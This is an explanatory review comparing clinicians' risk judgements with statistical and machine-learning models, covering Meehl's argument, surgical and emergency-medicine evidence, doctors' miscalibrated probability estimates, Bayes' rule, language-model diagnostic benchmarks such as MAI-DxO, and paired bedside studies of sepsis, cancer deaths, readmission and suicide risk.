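Different thresholds are a less convincing explanation for the six comparisons in which the rule flagged at least as many people as the clinicians did but missed a larger share of cases. Unless those results are due to chance, the clinicians predicted better.

In emergency departments, how clinical judgement compares with risk scores depends on the outcome being predicted. Veldhuis, Ridderikhof and colleagues, in *Performance of early warning and risk stratification scores versus clinical judgement*, found only six studies, with 6,419 patients, and judged four to be at high risk of bias. Staff and scores did not differ significantly in predicting death or deterioration. Staff were significantly better at predicting admission to intensive care in two studies and severe adverse events in one.

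The evidence from surgery is more favourable to statistical tools. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies with 33,657 patients ("gestalt" means judgement made without a tool). In all nine studies that compared surgeons with scoring tools in predicting death around the time of the operation, at least one tool discriminated better than the surgeons. Where tools were ahead, their AUC was higher by 0.05 on average. For complications, tools were ahead in five studies and behind in two, but none of the differences was significant.

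Surgeons also overestimated the risk of death in five of the six studies where this could be calculated. In the largest, which followed 5,099 heart surgery patients, the surgeons' average estimate was 1.64 times the actual death rate at 30 days. The scoring tool also overestimated, by a factor of 1.30. The surgeons were not told what period to consider, and by one year the death rate had exceeded their estimates. But the unspecified period does not fully explain the overestimation, because consultants' estimates were still 1.81 times the actual rate in a study of leg amputations that asked specifically about 30 days.

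### Why the two literatures disagree

Doctors in most of the medical studies had met their patients, so they may have had information that the models lacked, whereas Meehl asked how the two methods compare when both use the same facts. This extra information is the obvious explanation, but meeting the students did not help Sarbin's counsellors.

The surgical review allows a rough test of whether meeting the patient closes the gap between surgeons and tools, because in four of its studies surgeons judged written cases without seeing the patient. The largest advantage for a tool in predicting death, 0.13, came from one of these, but that study had only 30 cases. In another, with 150 written cases, the gap was an unremarkable 0.04. Two studies of surgeons who assessed patients in person found gaps of 0.13 in predicting complications. Meeting the patient therefore does not reliably close the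 gap. Whether it helps presumably depends on what there is to notice, and a patient's laboured breathing may be a better guide to the next two days than an interview is to a student's marks.

A second possibility is that medical scores are too simple. Sanders and colleagues searched only up to March 2013, before most machine learning in medicine, and many of the rules they reviewed were meant to be used by hand or from memory. But Sarbin's equation had only two variables, and a very simple formula can do well if its few inputs hold most of the useful information, as school rank probably does for university marks. A medical score can have nine inputs and still omit the one that matters, as the bleeding score did by leaving out blood thinners.

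Richer models might do better, but these reviews include hardly any. Yang and colleagues found only two studies of AI tools. One tool had an AUC of 0.88 against 0.84 for the surgeons, and the other had 0.86 against 0.92 for a single surgeon who judged 25 cases. This evidence is too limited to support conclusions about current AI.

The choice of outcome explains more of the difference between these findings. Emergency staff predicted admission to intensive care better than the scores did, but doctors decide who is admitted, so someone who knows the hospital can predict its decisions without being any better at predicting illness. Death depends less on such decisions. Emergency staff were not significantly better than the scores at predicting it, and surgeons were usually worse.

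The length of time a prediction covers may also matter. In the large heart surgery study, the tool outperformed the surgeons by 0.05 for deaths within 30 days and by 0.11 for deaths within a year. The surgeons gave one estimate for both periods, so this is only weak evidence. A larger gap over longer periods would fit with the poor record of the counsellors and psychiatrists in Meehl's book, who were mostly predicting behaviour over months or years.

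The way researchers choose and test the formula can also affect the comparison. In seven of the nine surgical studies of death, the investigators chose the tools themselves, and in one they tested a new tool on the same patients they had used to build it. Researchers who have developed a score also have a reason to publish when it outperforms clinicians. These practices favour the models, as does calculating a clinician's AUC from a yes-or-no answer, so they can't explain why models do less well in the medical reviews than in the psychological ones. Without these practices, the models might have done even worse.

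A different problem favours clinicians, because formulas lose accuracy as patients and treatments change. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades. An old score from another hospital is easier to outperform than an equation fitted to last year's students at the same university. This seems a plausible reason for part of the difference, though none of the reviews measures how much.

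The older studies are also poorly suited to questions about probabilities because they mostly counted correct yes-or-no predictions. Manski and Sheshinski point out that when a clinician says "yes", we learn only that they think the chance is at least 50%, and even that assumes they regard the two kinds of error as equally bad. A hit rate is therefore weak evidence of calibration. A clinician who says "yes" at a 10% chance because a missed case would be terrible is deliberately accepting a lower hit rate to miss fewer cases.

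### Does the formula win by definition?

Recht argues that Meehl's result follows almost automatically from the way he posed the question. Suppose everyone agrees on the recorded data *x* and on a score *S*(*p*, *y*) that penalises a prediction *p* when the outcome is *y* (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Everyone also agrees to judge predictors by their average score. Group people with identical data, and let *q* be the share of a group who have the event. If everyone in the group gets the same prediction *p*, the group's average penalty is

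*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0).

The only fact about the people in this expression is *q*, the frequency of the event among people with the same data, so the best prediction depends only on *q*. With the Brier score, the squared difference (*p* − *y*)², the best prediction is *q* itself.

In the earlier example, 10 of 100 patients with identical records are ill. Giving all of them a risk of 10% produces an average penalty of 0.09. If a doctor instead gives half of them 5% and the other half 15%, for reasons unrelated to who is ill, the estimates are still right on average, but the penalty rises to 0.0925. Any variation unrelated to who is ill increases the penalty, and people's estimates vary more than those of formulas.

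Recht calls the comparison between clinicians and formulas "a rigged game", because the outcomes and data have to be machine-readable and only the average counts. He adds that a person affected by a decision has more at stake in its effect on them than in its average effect. This is a fair complaint about some uses of formulas, but it applies less to a screening programme, which has to choose one policy for thousands of people and can hardly judge that policy except by its total results.

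The proof also applies only to the best possible rule, which uses the true frequencies. A real formula has to rely on estimates from a limited number of earlier patients, and Recht lists ways in which these go wrong, including missing data and too few or too many inputs. The proof therefore does not guarantee that an actual heart score is better than an actual cardiologist.

More importantly, the argument does not cover a clinician who has information that isn't in the record. If the doctor could see which of the 100 patients looked ill, and gave those patients a risk of 35% and the others 3.75%, the penalty would be 0.074. The lowest penalty any formula can achieve from the record alone is 0.09.

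Meehl accepted that clinicians should overrule a statistical table when they know a decisive fact that it leaves out. In his best-known example, a table shows that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but the clinician knows that the professor has a broken leg this week. Meehl argued, however, that clinicians often believe they have found such an exception, and that somebody should count how often they are right.

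### Facts that the formula leaves out

The economist Charles Manski thinks such facts are common in medicine. Manski and Sheshinski give the example of the US National Cancer Institute's Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool. An American guideline recommends more than routine surveillance for women whose five-year risk on this tool is above 1.7%. The tool uses eight items, including age, previous biopsies and the number of mothers, sisters or daughters with breast cancer. It leaves out other facts that a doctor can ask about, such as how old those relatives were when they fell ill, how many female relatives the woman has, whether any aunts or grandmothers had the disease, and how much she drinks.

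In this analysis, the extra facts can be worth at most the share of patients for whom they change the best decision, multiplied by the average gain for those patients. Clinicians who misread the facts lose some or all of this gain.

Suppose the tool gives 1,000 women a risk of 1.5%, below the threshold of 1.7%, so it flags none of them. Family history would show that 100 of them have a risk of 6% and the other 900 a risk of 1%. The benefit of flagging a woman is proportional to her risk minus the threshold, which is 4.3 points for each high-risk woman and minus 0.7 for each of the others. A doctor who interprets the family history perfectly gains 430 points over the tool. A doctor who recognises only half of the high-risk women gains 215, and would do worse than the tool only by also flagging more than 307 of the other 900. So a doctor can be quite bad at using the extra facts and still do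 better than the tool. If the two groups differed less in risk, the doctor would have much less room for error.

Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, makes a related criticism of how researchers measure accuracy. A treatment decision depends only on whether the estimated risk is above or below the treatment threshold. If the threshold is 10% and a patient's true risk is 12%, an estimate of 30% leads to the right decision and an estimate of 9% to the wrong one, although 9% is much closer to the true risk. Average error across patients and AUC can therefore favour a predictor that leads to worse decisions.

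Both points show only that clinicians could do better than a more accurate formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl's claim that extra information seldom helps is empirical, so a reply to it needs evidence. In five studies in the surgical review, researchers combined the surgeon's own estimate with a scoring tool in a statistical model. The combined model discriminated better than the tool alone in all five, by 0.04 on average, which suggests that the surgeons' estimates contained information missing from the tools. However, only three of the studies reported confidence intervals, and a combined model has an advantage if researchers test it on the same patients they used to fit it.

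It seems to matter whether the clinician or the statistical model combines the clinician's judgement with the statistical prediction. In one of Meehl's studies, counsellors who saw the formula's prediction before making their own were less accurate than the formula, though the difference was only borderline significant. Almost seventy years later, surgeons who saw the output of POTTER, a machine-learning tool for emergency surgery, predicted deaths better than they had without it, but still less well than POTTER alone. Data from past cases can be used to estimate how much weight a model should give a surgeon's opinion, but a surgeon looking at a tool's output has to guess when to overrule it.

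## Written and simulated cases: calibration and diagnostic accuracy

In a written-case study, researchers give every clinician the same description of a patient and ask for a judgement. The judgement is often a percentage, which lets researchers test calibration directly. The clinicians know nothing else about the patient, so any error comes from how they use the description or from what they already believe about the disease. The drawbacks are that clinicians lose whatever help they normally get from meeting the patient, and that careless answers harm no one.

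### Estimates before and after a test

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners in 2018 and 2019. About nine in ten were doctors, and just over half were residents, who are still in supervised training. The questionnaire described four patients:

- a 45-year-old woman at an annual visit, with no symptoms of breast cancer and no particular risk factors, who might have a mammogram,
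- a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain and a normal ECG, who might have an exercise stress test for cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart),
- a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a productive cough and reduced breath sounds on one side, who might have a chest X-ray for pneumonia,
- a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain, who might have a urine culture for a urinary tract infection.

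For each patient, the respondents estimated the chance of disease before the test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the right answers from published studies, using recent systematic reviews where they existed. The table gives the median estimate, with the panel's range in brackets.

| | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
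|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (below 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

All twelve medians are above the range. Morgan and colleagues describe the overestimates as two- to tenfold, which understates the error for breast cancer. The median estimate before the mammogram was about 17 times the top of the range, and after a normal mammogram it was more than 100 times too high.

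Inexperience explains little of this. Fully trained doctors put the woman's risk of breast cancer at 2% before the mammogram, compared with 5% among residents, but at 50% after a positive result. For pneumonia, their estimates were less accurate than the residents' before the X-ray (85% against 80%) and more accurate after a negative one (50% against 60%). The problem is not confined to American clinics either. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports interviews with 414 family doctors in Istanbul, who also overestimated the probability of disease. The scenarios were adapted from the American survey and included screening for breast, cervical and bowel cancer.

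Some of the panel's ranges are easier to dispute than others. The panel did not count bacteria in the urine without symptoms as an infection, a distinction that has become sharper over the years. A doctor who still calls this an infection would give a higher figure without misjudging anything about the patient. The pneumonia range is a consensus drawn from the literature, not from following up patients with exactly this woman's fever and breath sounds. The breast cancer range seems safer, because cancer rates by age are well known. Rounding may explain a little of the error there, since a doctor who answers in whole percentages must choose between 0% and 1%, but rounding 0.3% can't produce an answer of 5%.

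### The mammogram by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram. If π is the risk before the test, and TPR and FPR are the test's true and false positive rates, the risk after a positive result is

π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR].

Morgan and colleagues describe the strength of a test by its likelihood ratio. For a positive result this is TPR/FPR, or how many times more often the result occurs in ill people than in healthy ones. Their range for mammography is 13 to 33. A true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 4.5%, chosen here for illustration, give a ratio of 20. With a starting risk of 0.3%, the answer is

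0.003 × 0.90 / [0.003 × 0.90 + 0.997 × 0.045] = 5.7%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with counts of people. Of 10,000 women like this one, 30 have breast cancer, and 27 of them test positive. About 449 of the 9,970 women without breast cancer also test positive. So 27 of the about 476 women with a positive result have cancer.

People who neglect the base rate, which is how common the disease is, think only about how well the result fits the disease. In effect, they treat cancer and no cancer as equally likely before the test, so the formula gives 0.90/(0.90 + 0.045), or 95%, instead of 5.7%.

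Morgan and colleagues tested for this mistake with an abstract question about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. Respondents estimated the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease. The correct answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people there would be one true positive and about 50 false positives. The median response was 95%. Respondents apparently ignored the base rate, although the question stated it, and probably mistook the specificity, which is the chance that a healthy person tests negative, for the chance that a person who tests positive is ill.

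The mammogram answers were wrong for a different reason. Taking the medians at face value, the typical respondent used the wrong base rate but adjusted it correctly for the test result. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, where odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A risk of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 19, or a risk of 51%, close to the median answer of 50%.

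Individual answers varied widely around the medians. Morgan and colleagues calculated the likelihood ratio implied by each resident's two estimates. The median was 44, which is above the correct range, and the middle half of the ratios ranged from 9 to 196. Many residents therefore overreacted to the result. But a ratio of 44 applied to the true starting risk of 0.3% would have given a final risk of only 12%. Most of the error in the final answer came from the starting estimate, which a table of cancer rates by age would have corrected.

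With the stress test, most of the error came from how respondents revised their estimates after a positive result. The correct likelihood ratio is between 2.0 and 2.7, so they should have raised their estimate from 10% to around 20%, but they raised it to 70%. After a normal mammogram, the typical respondent left the estimate at 5%, although a correct update would have lowered it to about 1% or less.

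Even a crude statistical model supplies a reasonable starting risk, which would have corrected most of the mammogram error. It would have corrected much less of the stress test error unless it also combined the starting risk with the test result.

### Counting people instead of percentages

The version of the calculation with 10,000 women uses natural frequencies, which are counts of people instead of conditional percentages. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that doctors reason better with these, and Morgan and colleagues list them among the approaches that may improve decisions. The 449 false alarms are harder to overlook as a count than when they are implied by a specificity of 95.5%, which can make a positive result seem trustworthy.

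Natural frequencies help doctors update a probability after a test result, but they don't show how common the disease is. A doctor who thinks that 500 of the 10,000 women have cancer will count 450 true positives and about 428 false alarms and, with correct arithmetic, will put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at 51%. The format would probably help a good deal with the abstract question, which states the prevalence. It would barely change the typical mammogram answer unless somebody also told the doctor that 30 of the women have cancer, not 500.

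### Whether doctors act on the probabilities they state

A doctor's stated probability may not be the one that guides the doctor's decisions. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* suggests that some of Morgan and colleagues' respondents may have raised their estimates to account for the harm of a missed diagnosis. A doctor who thinks the chance of pneumonia is 35% might write 80% because failing to treat it would be dangerous. If so, the survey answers combine the doctors' risk judgements with their thresholds for treatment, and part of the apparent miscalibration is sensible caution about missing a diagnosis.

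The answers about normal mammograms give this some support. A doctor who believed that one woman in 20 still had breast cancer after a normal mammogram would be unlikely to send every woman with a normal result home until her next routine appointment. Doctors usually do exactly that, so they probably don't act on the 5% estimate. One participant told the researchers that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine".

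But the explanation does not account for the answers to the abstract question, where there was no patient to protect and the median answer was still 95% instead of 2%. The article also presents the explanation only as a hypothesis, and as one of several sources of error.

The treatment decisions in the survey do not show whether respondents overestimated the chance of disease or had a low threshold for treating it. After a positive culture, 71% would have given antibiotics to the man with foul-smelling urine, whose chance of infection was at most about 8%. After a positive stress test, 78% would have treated the woman with chest pain for ischaemia, when her chance of having it was at most 11%. After a *negative* chest X-ray, 73% would still have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia. Morgan and colleagues note that antibiotics are often appropriate when the chance of infection is only moderate.

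A better survey could separate the two. If each doctor judged several patients with the same suspected disease but different risks, researchers could see the stated probability at which the doctor began to treat and whether it was a plausible threshold. They could also pay respondents for accuracy, to give them a reason to report what they believed. Respondents to this survey were offered a $50 gift card for finishing, whatever their answers.

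Even if doctors' decisions are better than their risk estimates, the estimates matter when patients hear them. A woman who is told she has a 50% chance of cancer, when the chance is nearer 6%, may agree to medical care she would otherwise refuse. Another harm, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), is that a clinician who mistakes a false positive for the cause of a patient's symptoms may miss the real cause.

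### Language models on difficult cases

Four patients are enough to show that estimates are too high but too few to measure discrimination, which requires many cases with known answers. Researchers have tested diagnostic programs on written cases since the 1950s, and the long, difficult teaching cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* became the benchmark. The latest programs tested on them are large language models. These tests usually require a diagnosis rather than a risk estimate, so they measure diagnostic accuracy but not calibration.

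In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published such a comparison in *Science*. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that their system, MAI-DxO, identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 cases from the journal. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

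*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) had described the method and an earlier round of results. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model has the full case file and releases a finding only in reply to a specific request. If the original doctors never ordered a requested test, this model generates a result that fits the case, because a reply of "not available" would reveal that the request was misdirected. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and marks it correct if the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Physicians who checked 112 of the marks disagreed with five, mostly because they thought the marking was too strict.

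MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another picks tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches the costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

This design tests more than Morgan and colleagues' survey did, because each side had to collect information as well as combine it, in Meehl's terms. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the panel, it asked whether the patient had drunk hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795. A system that can question the patient may therefore obtain facts that a fixed score leaves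 out. However, a real patient might have denied drinking it, whereas the simulated patient answers every question from the file.

### How fair the comparison was

The 21 physicians in the 2025 round came from the United States and Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They worked under unusual conditions, typing their questions into a chat window without using search engines, language models or other online sources. These were prohibited because the published cases are on the internet and a search might have turned up the answer. The physicians had no time limit but spent an average of 12 minutes on a case. They were right in 20% of cases, and the best of them was right in 41%.

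In the later results, access to textbooks and online sources raised the physicians' score from 22% to 36%. The ban on references therefore accounted for 14 points of the 61-point gap, and the other 47 points remained.

The choice of physicians probably matters too. A primary care doctor would refer one of these patients to a specialist, and the journal picks its cases because they are hard and instructive. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a hospital's whole team. The *Science* comparison again used individual physicians. The gap was 33 points on the emergency cases, which are closer to ordinary work, compared with 47 points for physicians with references on the journal cases. The gap is narrower, as one would expect if the difficulty of the journal cases had exaggerated the difference, but it is still large.

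A different threshold for ordering tests is a less likely explanation. In the 2025 round, physicians who spent more on tests tended to be right more often, so some may have lost accuracy by spending less. But the physicians spent an average of $2,963 per case, while one version of MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time for about $2,400. The system was both more accurate and cheaper, so no trade-off between cost and accuracy would favour the physicians' results. The costs are rough estimates from one American health system's price list, and they leave out the pain, risk and delay that tests involve.

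The published cases might also have been in a language model's training data. To guard against this, Nori and colleagues developed the system without using the 56 most recent cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the rest, and the physicians worked only on those 56. Caution is still warranted because Microsoft built the system, designed the test and ran the comparison.

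Other researchers have reached similar results with less polished cases. A team at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of real patients from the hospital's emergency department, at three points between arrival and admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors across the team's experiments. Nobody had chosen these patients for their teaching value, which partly answers the objection to the journal cases. However, the model still relied on what staff had written down, which depended in part on what they had chosen to ask.

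HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues scored language models separately on five parts of clinical reasoning. The models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors draw up that list early, when they have little information. So a high score on the final diagnosis is not good evidence of how a model would perform at a first visit, let alone at a screening appointment.

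### Cases in which nobody is well

Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their set of journal cases contains no healthy people and no benign conditions, so they could not measure a false positive rate. This test would not penalize a system that always suspected a serious disease. In screening, where most people don't have the disease, such a system would produce too many false positives to be useful.

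Suppose a system examined the 10,000 women from the mammogram example and found 83% of the 30 cancers. This assumption is generous, because naming a disease in someone known to be ill is a different task from noticing one in someone who seems well. The system's usefulness would depend almost entirely on how many of the 9,970 women without cancer it wrongly flagged, which can't be estimated from the journal cases.

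| False positive rate | Cancers found | False alarms | Chance that a flagged woman has cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| 5% | 25 | 499 | 5% |
| 20% | 25 | 1,994 | 1% |

The emergency cases do not fill this gap, because people come to an emergency department when something is troubling them, and the scores EconoTimes reports are again for diagnostic accuracy. Neither set of cases shows whether a model's probabilities are calibrated at the low risks that matter in screening, where it would have to distinguish a risk of 0.3% from one of 3%. Morgan and colleagues' respondents made their largest proportional errors on low-risk patients, and the diagnostic scores do not show whether a language model would do better.

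Researchers could write cases about healthy people too, but a set with a realistic proportion of ill people would have to be very large. At 12 minutes a case, one physician would need about 2,000 hours to judge 10,000 women, of whom 30 would have cancer. Researchers can instead include a much higher proportion of ill people than a clinic would see. This lets them measure both false-positive and false-negative rates, but physicians who notice that a third of the cases are cancers may start to expect cancer, and their error rates may then differ from those in a real clinic.

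Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently. The information would come from patients, who forget or omit details, rather than from a case file that readily supplies them, and the physicians could also use what they notice in person.

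## Bedside studies in which clinician and model judge the same patients

In a paired study, a clinician caring for a patient records an estimate of the patient's risk before anyone knows the outcome. The model scores the same patient from the data available at that point, and researchers later check both predictions against what happened. Because the clinician and the model judge the same patients, neither can gain from having easier ones. Unlike clinicians who judge written cases, the clinician has met the patient and can use information the model doesn't have, such as a grey complexion or a relative's account of the past week.

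A study comparing clinicians with a model has to include patients who turn out to be well. In *Diagnosing pancreatic cancer in general practice*, family doctors suspected cancer in 32.7% of 259 patients with pancreatic cancer who came to them with symptoms. In 32.6%, they suspected neither cancer nor any other serious illness. Everyone in the sample had cancer, so these figures can't give a false positive rate. Without a model's predictions for the same patients, they also can't show whether a model would have done better. *Symptoms, signs, and tests* cites research on a broader group of patients, in which family doctors distinguished cancer from other conditions "reasonably well".

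Following up every patient avoids much of the selective labels problem, but treatment can still distort the results. A doctor who sees that a patient is in danger may prevent the outcome they predicted, and the prediction then counts as a false alarm. Doctors in these studies acted on their own predictions but usually had not seen the model's, so treatment probably lowers the doctors' measured accuracy more than the model's.

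### Early sepsis

In one study, emergency doctors predicted sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, better than a machine-learning model did. Fifteen minutes after each critically ill patient arrived, doctors at a city hospital rated the chance of sepsis from 0 to 100 (Knack and colleagues, 2024, *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis*). Of 2,484 patients, 275 (11%) had a diagnosis of sepsis at discharge. The doctors' AUC was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.92), compared with 0.84 (0.82 to 0.87) for a model fitted to the data available at 15 minutes and 0.66 or 0.67 for four standard screening scores. Using data from the first hour made little difference.

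SGEM's *More Than a Feeling* (2024), a critique from an emergency medicine podcast, points out that at 15 minutes the records held enough data to calculate the full SOFA score for only 2% of patients and the SIRS score for only 7%. But the simplest score, qSOFA, was available for everyone and did no better than the others. Clinicians also normally combine these scores with their own suspicion of infection, so testing a score alone understates its value in practice. Neither the missing data nor the testing of scores alone explains why the doctors outperformed the fitted model.

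The reference standard is a bigger problem, because sepsis has no definitive test and the hospital doctors who made the final diagnosis may have read the emergency doctor's notes. If the notes influenced the diagnosis, the emergency doctors were partly predicting the effect of their own opinion, which would raise their AUC. Some patients may also have developed sepsis only after the first hour. The researchers counted ten patients as missed because the doctor's rating was 50 or lower, but SGEM notes that all ten received antibiotics in the emergency department, so the doctors evidently had lower thresholds for treatment.

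The median rating was 81 for patients with sepsis and 8 for the others. These medians are far apart, but they do not show whether the ratings were calibrated. Checking that would require knowing how often patients rated at, say, 60 had sepsis.

Doctors did less well in a study where they judged patients with sepsis from their records. *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction* reports that, among 100 patients, a model identified 92% of those who died within 31 days, while doctors identified 72%, with similar false positive rates (22% and 26%). Not seeing the patients may have put the doctors at a disadvantage, but they were also predicting death instead of a diagnosis, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the value of being at the bedside.

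### Death after admission for cancer

The model outperformed clinicians in *Comparing Clinician Estimates versus a Statistical Tool for Predicting Risk of Death*, a study of 911 patients with solid tumours at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in 2022. On the afternoon after each admission, researchers emailed the patient's clinicians to ask for the probability that the patient would die within 45 days. The model was a regression fitted to 14,591 earlier admissions at the same hospital. It relied mainly on routine blood tests, along with age, sex, body measurements and recent admissions.

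Within 45 days, 229 patients (25%) died. The model's AUC was 0.834 and the clinicians' was 0.753, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.036 to 0.125. The model was very well calibrated, while the clinicians consistently overestimated the risk. For any decision that required a risk of at least 50%, acting on the clinicians' estimates would have done more harm than flagging nobody. That would not happen with calibrated estimates, because at least half of the flagged patients would be among those who died.

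Depauw, Bogaert and colleagues (2022), in *PREMIUMS*, found that intensive care staff at a Belgian hospital also overestimated risk. The staff's predictions of death in the unit averaged 15.1%, but 8.5% of patients died there. Clinicians can therefore overestimate risk when they meet the patient as well as when they judge written cases.

Clinicians who had known the cancer patient for a week or more had an AUC of 0.804, compared with 0.728 for those who had known the patient for less time. Familiarity may provide useful information, although the two groups judged different patients. Calibration was poor even among the clinicians who had known their patients longer.

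The clinicians also estimated risk as 6 percentage points higher for Black patients, and 8 points higher for Asian patients, than for white patients with the same model-predicted risk. The difference could reflect prejudice or information the model lacked. To find out which, researchers would have to check whether more of these patients died than the model predicted.

The model had some advantages in this comparison. It came from the hospital where the researchers tested it, and they excluded 69 admissions for which it could not produce a score. Clinicians answered only 31% of the emails, and those who answered may have been better or worse judges than the rest. These factors seem unlikely to account for the whole gap in calibration.

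### Readmission to a safety-net hospital

Doctors and a model can rank patients equally well and still appear to have very different strengths. In *Man vs. Machine*, Nguyen, Washington and colleagues (2021) studied 1,183 stays at Parkland Hospital in Dallas, a safety-net hospital that treats many poor and uninsured people. On the day a patient was due to go home, a doctor rated the risk of readmission within 30 days on a five-point scale. The model used 24 items from the electronic record. About 21% of the patients were readmitted, and the doctors and the model each had an AUC of 0.66.

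To calculate true and false positive rates, the researchers counted the top two points on the doctors' scale as high risk. For the model, they counted the top two of five risk bands taken from an earlier study.

| | Patients flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 26% | 43.9% | 21.0% |
| Model | 56% | 75.2% | 51.1% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the doctors underestimated the risk and the model overestimated it. The reported rates do not show this, because they depend on the thresholds the researchers chose for the doctors and the model. A score of 4 on the doctors' five-point scale is not a probability, so their calibration is unknown. Because the AUCs were equal, the simplest explanation for the table is that the model's threshold was much lower than the doctors'.

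The model ranked patients slightly better than the doctors did in the 296 cases where the doctor thought a social or mental health problem was the most likely reason for a return. The researchers had expected the doctors to do better, because they would know about a patient's housing, family or drug use. Doctors could evidently know that a patient had such a problem without knowing how much it raised the risk.

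### Suicide attempts

*Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) compared three sources of information on 1,818 psychiatric patients in a Boston emergency department. Clinicians rated the chance of a suicide attempt, an algorithm scored each patient's earlier medical records, and patients answered a questionnaire on a tablet. An estimated 12.9% of the patients attempted suicide within a month.

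For suicide attempts in that month, the AUC was 0.67 for the clinicians, 0.71 for the records and 0.76 for the patients' own answers. The standard errors were 0.04 or 0.05, so the order is uncertain. For attempts within six months, the gap between the clinicians (0.60) and the patients' answers (0.77) was much wider. The clinicians' figure comes from a model that used all their survey answers, including whether the patient had recently had suicidal thoughts, so it does not measure their percentage estimates alone.

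The clinicians were asked to estimate each patient's risk without treatment, but the follow-up recorded what happened after whatever treatment the patient received. This makes calibration hard to judge, because a clinician who estimated the untreated risk correctly could appear to have overestimated the risk.

A later study suggests that clinicians collect more useful information than they use. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) summarises the study, in which Kate Bentley and colleagues examined 89,957 patients in 12 hospitals. In emergency departments, clinicians' overall rating of minimal, low, moderate or high risk had an AUC of 0.60 for attempts within 90 days. A model using the 87 items that clinicians recorded in the same assessments reached 0.76. In outpatient clinics, the figures were 0.77 and 0.87. Some of the difference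 arises because a four-level rating leaves many patients tied. The rest resembles a result from one of the studies Meehl reviewed, in which a formula combining readers' ratings of case notes predicted clients' progress better than the readers did.

### Adding the clinician's judgement to the model

A less accurate clinician may still have private information. The simplest way to look for it is to add the clinician's judgement to the model and see whether prediction improves. If *m* is the model's risk for a patient and *q* is the clinician's, researchers can fit the equation

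log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log-odds(*m*) + *g* × log-odds(*q*).

If *g* is clearly above zero, the clinician's judgement helps to predict the outcome even when the model's predicted risk is known. The clinician's estimates do not have to be calibrated, because the fitted weights can correct for them being consistently too high or too extreme. The table gives the AUCs from three studies that combined the predictions in broadly this way.

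| Outcome | Clinician | Model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 45 days | 0.753 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Suicide attempt within a month, model using records | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Suicide attempt within a month, model using patients' answers | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The improvements for death and readmission are statistically significant. In the Sloan Kettering study, the clinicians ranked patients less accurately than the model and overstated the risk, yet adding their estimates still improved the model's predictions. The clinicians may not have needed to see the patients to make this improvement, because the model left out cancer stage and how well the patient could manage daily activities, both of which a clinician might find elsewhere in the notes.

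The clinicians' assessments of suicide risk seem to add something to the medical records but almost nothing to the patients' own answers. That would make sense if clinicians mostly learned in the interview what patients also typed into the tablet. Both gains are within the range of sampling error, so the sample is too small to be sure.

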